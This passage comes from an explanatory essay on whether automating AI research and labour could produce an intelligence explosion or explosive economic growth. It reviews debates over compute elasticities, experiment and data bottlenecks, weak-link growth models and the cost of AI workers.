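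Patel doubted that the link between hardware and algorithms was causal. He said OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with much less computing power because it had a clearer vision and concentrated its effort. Erdil replied that this is compatible with hardware and research being complements, since a company can also run short of good research. A laboratory that wastes its chips may lose to a rival with fewer that uses them well. Erdil's reply answers Patel's counterexample but weakens Besiroglu's evidence, because rich laboratories also attract many of the best researchers, so the laboratories' success could come from either input.

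Patel suggested asking AI researchers, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had done. He asked them how much slower their work would go with one thirtieth of the computing power. According to Patel, they said they would make about a third of their normal progress.

Kokotajlo chose one thirtieth because he imagined AI researchers who work 30 times faster than people. For each day's worth of thinking, they would have only a thirtieth of the usual computing power. If they make a third of a day's normal progress in that time and fit 30 such days into one calendar day, research goes ten times faster on the same chips. (Patel also described the answer as a drop of one third, which would imply a speed-up of 20 times.)

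With equal weights, a speed-up of ten implies an elasticity of about 1.8, well above the threshold. But the same answer fits an elasticity of 1 if computing power has a weight of about a third, or 0.83 if the weight is about a quarter. In the last case the ceiling would be close to 1,000. If the researchers are right, a fixed supply of chips would not prevent a large acceleration at the start, though it might end it later.

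Erdil questioned whether the researchers could know, because nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has 30 times less computing power. One person who loses most of their computing power can still learn from colleagues and competitors who have kept theirs. Besiroglu added that researchers often overstate the role of ideas. For example, they might say a new method came from a physics equation when they actually added that story afterwards to impress reviewers.

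Patel also wondered whether wartime production was a useful comparison, since governments sometimes had to make far more of something while one input was scarce. Erdil thought materials were the wrong comparison because one can often replace another. A country without aluminium can build aircraft from worse metals and burn more fuel. He expected labour and capital to be more like an army's generals and soldiers, since excellent generals can't do much with only 100 men.

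### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Davidson replies that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, *K* would then stand for experiments and grow along with *L*. If both grow in proportion to software efficiency, so does *R*, whatever the elasticity, and *R* no longer has a ceiling.

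Better software alone can drive the process only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful as leading models improve. But researchers may need to test new ideas on models close to the leading ones. Whitfill and Wu note that more efficient software benefits experiments and the main training run equally. If each experiment must be a tenth of the size of the largest run, a company that could run ten experiments before the software improved can still run only ten.

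Davidson has two answers. The first is that researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller and smaller tests. The second is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against values such as 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers during those years, who could have made up for some of the shortage. The leading companies also gained a larger share of the world's chips, so the number of experiments they could run may have fallen less than the world's total.

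The dispute is therefore about whether improvements that researchers find on small models also work on large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch, calls this a key crux. If small tests are reliable, a million AI researchers can screen ideas with little computing power and use large runs only for the best ones. But if an important idea helps only large models, small tests will lead them to discard it.

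Davidson gives several other reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in manufacturing:

- Economists usually measure elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten, far beyond the range of the data.
- Their estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
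- Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods because firms find new ways of working. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.
- Some improvements need few large experiments, such as better tools around an existing model. Researchers can concentrate on whichever approach uses the least computing power.

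He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this partly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Like Kokotajlo's survey, this judgement has the weakness that it draws on researchers who have never worked with a nearly unlimited supply of colleagues.

Davidson therefore thinks chips are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. Within his range, though, the formula's results already differ noticeably for a thousandfold increase in labour, which makes research either 10 or 32 times faster. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software-only explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. In 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still called the evidence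 on computing power mixed.

### Waiting for results

Even with plenty of chips, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still need experimental results and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Davidson's formula does not include the time a single experiment takes.

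Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a 2026 essay in which Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work ten times faster and would not stop for nights or weekends. Suppose a project takes a week of thinking followed by a week-long training run. Thinking 50 times faster shortens the project from 14 days to just over 7. A laboratory's total output might rise much more than that, because AI researchers could work on other projects during the run. They gain little, however, when their next step depends on the run's result.

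The longest wait is the three-month training run for a new leading model. A company could shorten it, but a one-month run on the same chips would do only a third as much computation, so the software would have to be three times as efficient to produce an equally good model. If efficiency rose a thousandfold, the company could use a factor of 10 to shorten the run to nine days and the remaining factor of 100 to train a better model. Training time would therefore slow an explosion most at the beginning, before efficiency had risen much.

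### Does AI research need data from outside?

A company in a software-only explosion would also have a roughly fixed supply of data from the real world. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, that this would slow AI research. Designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and judging which ideas are promising take practice, and much of what people know about them has never been written down. Reed imagines that every employee of TSMC wears a camera and describes their work aloud. In this scenario, collecting enough recordings takes months, and the first attempt to learn from them fails. Such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

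The TSMC example is about making chips, which a software-only explosion does not require. AI companies already employ the experts whose skills their systems would need to learn, and they have much of those experts' work recorded in code and experiment logs. Reed's argument applies more strongly to the next stage, when AI systems have to learn jobs that AI companies do not do themselves.

Peter McIntyre's company builds practice environments in which AI models learn from trial and error. He says a shortage of experts already limits this work. For instance, to build environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire.

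Davidson expects future AI to need less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving car needs, so more efficient learning must be possible. Automated researchers might find out how. But teenagers have spent years watching the world before they start to drive, so the 20 hours understate what they needed to learn. Reed adds that efficient learning does not help when the necessary data does not exist.

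In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study he ran with Jerry Han comparing data sets and model designs released between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Ho and Whitfill had written that evidence of this kind could make a software explosion less likely. Patel draws a different conclusion because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in other fields, so AI systems could take it over along with the rest of AI research. But the study covered public data sets for pre-training, while the shortage McIntyre describes concerns practice in specific skills later in training.

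### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubted that training on tasks with checkable answers would lead to AI that learns as people do. By November 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years or even months.

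Patel's main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and Patel writes that it took 88 hours. He attributes this progress to how easily a computer can check the answers, and argues that AI research also has checkable results, since a new training method either produces a better model or doesn't.

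The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians value a new theory more than a long list of solved problems, while AI companies mostly want methods that work. Persistently searching and combining known ideas could therefore be much more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians. His example is the transformer. Many researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, before the 2017 paper that introduced the design, and a friend of his who works in AI believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

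Cindy Wu, another critic, replied on X that most of the difficulty lies in defining what to measure. An AI system that optimises a poor measure will learn to score well without becoming more capable. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see during training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that a real improvement in learning usually shows up on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also worked for images.

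These answers make it more plausible that AI could learn to do AI research, but they do not show that research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Checking a new training method takes far more computing power than checking a formal proof. Researchers have to train a model, and they may need a very large one to be sure that the method works at full size. Patel's test with texts from before 1700 would require training a new model from scratch for every method. In Davidson's formula, progress in mathematics shows how quickly *L* could grow, but the dispute over chips is about what happens when *K* stays fixed.

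In late November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still disagreed about how likely a software-only explosion was. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil expected AI systems to use their chips and data more efficiently but thought there was too little evidence that the feedback would continue through many factors of ten.

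### How to measure the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves the software. The best researchers tend to work where there are the most chips, a problem that affects all the historical evidence and that random assignment would solve. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Besiroglu told Patel that some AI companies already have several pre-training teams with different numbers of people and amounts of computing power, but none had published the results.

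He doubted that even those results would settle much, because the differences between the teams are too small. Under Davidson's formula, 30 times as much labour on the same chips would make research 1.9 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.5 times faster at an elasticity of 1, a difference an experiment could probably detect. An elasticity of 0.83 would give 4.1 times, which is hard to distinguish from 5.5 in noisy data. With a thousand times as much labour, the figures would be 10 times at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at 1.

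Once AI agents can do most of the research, a company could run a trial that assigns one agent to some projects and a thousand to others, a range no company could cover by hiring people. Each project would need the same fixed budget for experiments, separate from the chips that run the agents. The company would also have to keep the teams from copying one another, or the trial would have the same spillovers that Erdil saw in Kokotajlo's survey. It would then have to test the winning methods in a full-size training run, which only a few companies can afford.

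## How far would abundant intelligence raise output while other inputs stay scarce?

Even if AI companies overcome the shortage of chips for experiments, very capable AI would still have to raise the output of farms, hospitals and building sites to transform the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traces the differences between experts' forecasts mainly to disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve.

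In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that economists and AI researchers disagree mostly because economists think weak links will seriously limit growth. Weak links are the tasks that stay slow however fast the rest become.

### Why automated tasks shrink as a share of spending

The idea owes something to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded even though most of its other parts worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the principle that one failed part can ruin the whole.

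Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied it to automation. (One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies the estimates of *r*.) In their model, the economy needs many tasks that complement one another. People do some of them, and machines do the fraction *β* that firms have automated:

*Y* = *A* × (*β*^(1−*ρ*) *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*)^(1−*ρ*) *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

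*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the general level of technology. As in Davidson's formula for AI research, a negative *ρ* means that the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

Each newly automated task raises the machines' share of spending. But as machines multiply, the goods they make get cheaper, which pushes that share down. Those goods are a poor substitute for everything else, so people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price.

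An economy might spend half its income on factory goods and half on personal care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If machines then made a hundred times as many factory goods while the amount of care stayed the same, total output would nearly double, and factory goods would fall from 50% of spending to 1%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy.

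Aghion and his co-authors show that the two forces can balance, with output growing at a steady exponential rate, if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In their model, labour still earns about two thirds of income when people do almost none of the tasks, because the few they do are essential and expensive. This could explain why American growth has stayed at about 2% a year through 150 years of automation.

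Computers fit the pattern. Computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have devoted a larger share of their spending to computers as prices fell.

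### What free intelligence would be worth

The formula used earlier for an economy's energy supply also gives a quick estimate of the gains from AI. Let *s* be the share of spending that now goes to the tasks AI can take over, *Z* the output of those tasks and *X* the output of all the others. With an elasticity of 0.5 and everything starting at 1,

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/*X* + *s*/*Z*)

If AI makes *Z* unlimited and *X* does not change, the last term disappears and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its initial level. For any other elasticity *σ* below 1, Jones and Tonetti raise this result to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*). The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

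| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Automating only some tasks raises output by a limited amount. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of free software would make the country only 2% richer. Even if half of all tasks became free, output would only double, as it would after 35 years of growth at 2% a year.

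The last tasks to be automated matter most. At the same elasticity, output doubles when the free share rises from zero to 50%, and it doubles again when the share rises from 90% to just 95%. A task that seems minor today would limit output in a far larger economy once machines did nearly everything else.

The results also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The studies they cite put the elasticity between labour and capital at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

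With their elasticity, AI that did half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% from an essay by Charles Jones, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.75, the same AI would make output eight times as large.

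All these figures assume that the other inputs stay fixed, which means that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. Suppose instead that AI does half of all labour, and that the displaced workers move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well, doubling the labour in those jobs. If labour and capital each account for half of the remaining spending, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises to 1/(⅓ × ½ + ⅓) = 2 times its original level, rather than 1.5 times. Office workers would need time to become nurses or electricians, so the early gain would be closer to the lower figure. Extra income would also pay for new machines and buildings, which would raise output further.

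### How soon growth would accelerate

The table compares two states of the economy but does not show how long the move between them takes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, try to estimate the timing of this, starting with how much automation contributed to past growth. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at their actual rate, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

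This also makes the 2% figure for free software less discouraging than it looks. That figure is the gain in output from unlimited amounts of what software already does, whereas AI matters mostly because it could do things that software has never done.

Jones and Tonetti base their history on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool of which tasks machines had taken over by each date, a step they call heroic. By those estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. There is no official count to compare them with.

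They then simulate the future in a model where automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In one version, AI continues the past pattern of American business. In the other, the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry. The table shows results from their March 2026 draft, which they call preliminary.

| | AI continues past automation | The economy improves like computers |
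|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but more than 75 years from now | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

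In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them, so no one could tell from growth figures in that period which would happen.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ, that works much like Yudkowsky's *k*. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is roughly

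Φ = (growth of workers' productivity + automation rate/(1 − *σ*)) / growth of output

They assume that workers become 0.5% more productive each year and that output initially grows by 3%. An automation rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3 then give a Φ of (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about 1. The exact figure in their model is 0.95, so growth settles at 19% a year after a very long transition. In the computer version, Φ is about 2. Even then, the explosion takes around 40 years because the last weak links limit output until machines take them over.

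The slow version is so close to the threshold that a small change in its assumptions can change the long-run result. With an elasticity of 0.5 and everything else the same, the formula gives (0.5 + 3.4)/3, or 1.3, and growth would eventually explode in this version too. The simulations are therefore more informative about the next few decades, when growth in the slow version rises slowly whatever happens later, than about the long run.

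In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He added that a change can be very large even if it takes 30 years instead of five.

### When more intelligence stops helping

Unlike Jones and Tonetti, Kording and Marinescu (2025) separate thinking from physical work. This division is central to the model in their Brookings Institution working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. One of them comes from AI research and the other from economics, and they wanted to find out which assumptions divide the two fields.

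Their model economy has an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The intelligence sector covers everything a person could do remotely, which may be a large part of all work, since 60% of workers could telework at the height of the Covid pandemic. Surgery and classroom teaching require thought, but they belong to the physical sector because someone has to be there. Each sector has its own kind of capital, and workers can move between them. The two sectors' outputs combine to produce the economy's total output.

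Kording and Marinescu treat the outputs of the intelligence and physical sectors as complements, so more intelligence makes physical production more useful but can't fully replace it. As AI improves, the intelligence sector's output can grow without limit, while total output approaches a ceiling set by the physical sector. They call this intelligence saturation. Raising total output beyond that ceiling requires more physical production.

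The effect on wages is less predictable. AI makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do. It also pushes workers out of the intelligence sector and into physical jobs, where they compete with one another. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more intelligence tasks. Early wage growth would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

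The speed of AI progress can change this result. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and level off some time after AI has replaced every worker in the intelligence sector. Wages rise because output grows fast enough to outweigh the effect of workers crowding into physical jobs.

Wages also depend on how easily virtual products can replace physical ones, such as an online course replacing a classroom. If replacement is easy, automation raises output more, but it also hurts wages more when automation is high, because people have fewer protected jobs to move into. Once AI does all the intelligence work, however, output in this economy has no ceiling, and further growth in AI can keep raising wages. Kording and Marinescu conclude that economists and AI experts disagree largely over whether the two sectors are complements or substitutes.

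Jones illustrates the same forces with individual jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects wages to rise in a job like theirs if AI automates 75% of the tasks, but to fall in a job such as driving for Uber if AI takes over all of it.

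Some of the evidence for saturation is weak. Kording and Marinescu point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. But as Yudkowsky told Chollet, we can infer little from differences between people about what a very different kind of mind could do. The disappointing results of virtual schooling during the pandemic are more relevant because they show that good teaching materials do not replace a classroom, at least for many children.

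The model also treats intelligence as an input to production and leaves out its role in inventing new technology. An AI that designs a better robot raises the limit on a factory's output beyond what the factory could get from its existing machines. Jones and Tonetti include this effect, and it causes growth to accelerate in their model.

### Can intelligence work around its limits?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends a position between saturation and a sudden explosion in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much an additional unit of intelligence is worth when other things are scarce, and lists what limits its value:

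- Physical processes are slow. A cell culture grows at its own pace, however clever the biologist.
- Data may be missing, and thinking harder cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Human institutions, including laws and customs, restrict what anyone may do or how quickly.
- The laws of physics set limits that no technology can exceed.

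Amodei claims that intelligence eventually makes it possible to get around several of these limits, though not the laws of physics. For example, biologists can't make patients respond to a drug faster, but they may find an early sign in the blood that shows whether it is working. Engineers can build instruments to collect the missing data.

In terms of the models above, Amodei expects the scarce inputs to become more plentiful or easier to replace as AI improves, while the table of free tasks holds constant their supply and how easily they can be replaced. Davidson similarly argues, about AI research, that elasticities tend to be higher over long periods. Neither argument implies that output jumps as soon as AI becomes very capable, because people and machines still have to build the instruments and test the early signs of a drug's success.

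Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to the work people still do. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation with a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. More capable AI might take over those decisions. The comparison therefore shows what happens when machines speed up only part of the work. It doesn't refute Amodei, because it leaves open how far a machine could get by looking for ways around the other limits.

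Institutions may be the hardest of Amodei's limits to judge. In an afternoon, an AI could draft a better rule for approving medicines, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and its members may refuse for reasons unrelated to the rule's quality.

### If machines take over the scarce tasks too

The best reply to the weak-link view is that, even if its model is right, people may not remain the weak link for long. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI and robots can do every task, output depends only on the amount of capital and its productivity. The feedback that Besiroglu and Erdil expect, in which machines help build more machines, could then continue without being limited by a shortage of workers.

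*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a Bayesian Investor blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once people no longer do the scarce ones. The author expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario in a newer version of the simulations reaches 13% by then. The author thinks that different dates for human-level robots explain nearly all of the disagreement.

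By Jones and Tonetti's figures, this would be a large break with the past. They estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To cut that to 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year. That rate starts at 1.7% in the slow simulation and at only 4% even in the computer version.

Bayesian Investor gives reasons to expect such a break. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they cannot show much effect from AI that learns across many tasks. METR has found that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and the blogger expects physical tasks to follow the same pattern. He thinks robots now mainly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering rather than new insights.

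The step from METR's results to robots is the weakest part of the argument. METR measures work on computers, where an AI can easily practise millions of times and a mistake rarely breaks anything. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, an American military research agency, in 2005. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve much more slowly than software. However, past progress in self-driving cars and robotics doesn't show how fast robots will improve once much better AI helps to design and control them.

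Growth could also be very fast for two decades even if people always had to do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night or running a kindergarten. In their model, if some tasks always require people, growth cannot accelerate forever and eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. Before then, making the other 95% of tasks free would raise output 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. If the change took twenty years, growth would average about 16% a year in the first case and 6.6% in the second.

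Other inputs would stay scarce even if labour became abundant. Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. Robots could build more power stations, so a shortage of energy might delay growth but not cap it for long. Land and natural resources are harder to expand, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more of either.

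## Can automation across many sectors produce explosive growth?

Besiroglu and Erdil expect explosive growth mainly because, if AI could do most human work, companies could build workers as they now build machines. So far, workers have been scarce for the same reason as land, because nobody can build more of them. A firm can spend its profits on more machines, but no amount of investment gives a country more adults by next year.

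In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three arguments for explosive growth and assess nine against it. They use the usual threshold of 30% a year but measure growth from the highest earlier level of world output, so recovery from a disaster does not count as explosive growth.

### When companies can build workers

A second identical factory with an identical workforce doubles a firm's production, because both factories can use the same design. Similarly, an economy that doubles its capital and labour doubles its output without any new ideas. If it also has new ideas, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

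Erdil and Besiroglu put this into a short equation:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything the economy can produce more of by investing. The exponent *β* measures how much output responds to *K*. Today *K* consists of machines and buildings, and *β* is well below 1. If AI can replace human labour, *K* includes AI workers too, and *β* moves close to 1.

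The economy also invests in research, which gets harder over time. Erdil and Besiroglu set *r* to 0.32, an estimate that follows from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Growth then accelerates if *β* + 0.32 is greater than 1, so *β* must be above 0.68. The table shows how output changes when *K* and research effort both double.

| Value of *β* | Output after the doubling | What follows |
|---|---|---|
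| 0.4 (roughly machines and buildings alone) | 1.6 times | Growth fades unless the workforce grows |
| 0.68 | 2 times | Growth stays steady |
| 1 (AI can do all work) | 2.5 times | Growth accelerates |

Growth can therefore accelerate even if ideas get much harder to find. It can also accelerate if land or energy holds output back somewhat, since *β* can fall to 0.68 before the effect disappears.

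According to the same theory, for thousands of years higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1900 because families had fewer children as they grew richer, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that economists dispute how well the theory fits the distant past, for which data are poor, and that rival theories treat institutions as more fundamental.

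### Growth without new ideas

Explosive growth might not require any improvement in technology. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap the machines would have to be. In their model, labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and the economy invests a share *s* of its output in AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

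$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

To estimate the cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, for which their best guess is 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 prices for chips and electricity, that much computing power costs about $15,000. The table applies their formula to this case and three others.

| Assumption | Cost of an AI worker | Share of output the economy must invest |
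|---|---|---|
| Best guess | $15,000 | 20% |
| The brain does ten times as much computation | $150,000 | 100% |
| The same, after chip prices halve every 2.5 years for ten years | $9,400 | 14% |
| Best guess, plus a $100,000 robot for each AI worker | $115,000 | 83% |

Many Western countries have invested 20% of their output, so explosive growth looks feasible under the best guess. The last row shows how much this depends on robots. Its price of $100,000 is roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu quote for an industrial welding robot, which they leave out of their main calculation. Many AI workers would not need a body, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. But if most of the remaining work were physical, robot prices could matter more than chip prices.

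The formula also leaves out wear. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year, the economy has to invest about 40% of its output, a share some East Asian countries have reached. A rush to buy chips would also raise their price. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

A less obvious difficulty is demand. Doubling a country's population may double its output without making anyone richer, because the new people also consume. AI workers don't consume, so for output to grow a hundredfold, each person would have to consume or invest a hundred times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times over, with no new technology.

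Growth could also be explosive for a while if output made one large jump. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, unlimited AI labour in 90% of tasks would raise output tenfold if no displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they all move, which gives those tasks ten times as much labour and raises output a hundredfold. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 17.5 years, so growth would reach the threshold only if automation happened within that time. If AI labour were limited and added only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument from a one-time jump their weakest.

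### What could hold growth back

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" rates each of nine counterarguments "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. The most serious counterarguments are about regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and unreliable AI.

Governments could restrict large training runs or forbid the unsupervised use of AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be enormous and better software would make the forbidden systems ever cheaper to train. They point out that Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban. However, a government has more power to enforce a domestic rule about who may treat patients than an export ban, which tries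 to control what foreigners do.

Land and energy leave room for output to grow many times over. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow about 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% a year.

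Building machines fast enough may be harder. China's economy grew about 10% a year for a long period and about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would require the world to double China's best rate. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the chance of a new bottleneck from how often bottlenecks have appeared in the past. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the first farming societies, and one bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. A version of Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates tenfold. They settle on a lower probability because they think the threshold of 0.68 is easy to meet.

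Slow automation could spread the gains over too many years for growth to be explosive. If AI eventually makes output 10,000 times larger but takes 80 years to do so, growth averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation would follow AI's first noticeable effect on the economy within 30 to 40 years at the very most. The same gain over that period means average growth of 26–36% a year. Even on their assumptions, average growth in the slowest case is close to the threshold for explosive growth, although growth would be faster towards the end, when machines took over the last and most valuable tasks.

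If developers can't make AI systems reliable, people will have to keep checking the systems' work and making the important decisions. Suppose people still do a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a third. Output would then rise at most eightfold, even if everyone moved into the remaining work, and growth would average 30% a year only if the whole rise happened within eight years.

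Obstacles that are each unlikely to block explosive growth can together be likely to block it. If five independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be 44%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are related, which makes the total risk smaller than this calculation suggests. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all work, and that estimates below 20% are unreasonable. In 2021, Davidson tentatively put the chance at 30%.

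In their view, the main link between the obstacles is how much many intelligent machines can achieve together. The more powerful intelligence turns out to be, the more easily the machines will get around every bottleneck. Mowshowitz made the same argument against the "horsepower explosion" comparison, and the two people who drew that comparison had already accepted a version of his argument here.

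### Is AI worth more in research or in ordinary work?

If labour is the input that matters most, AI may contribute more by doing ordinary jobs than by doing science. Matthew Barnett and Erdil argue this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim that using it for everything else would add more.

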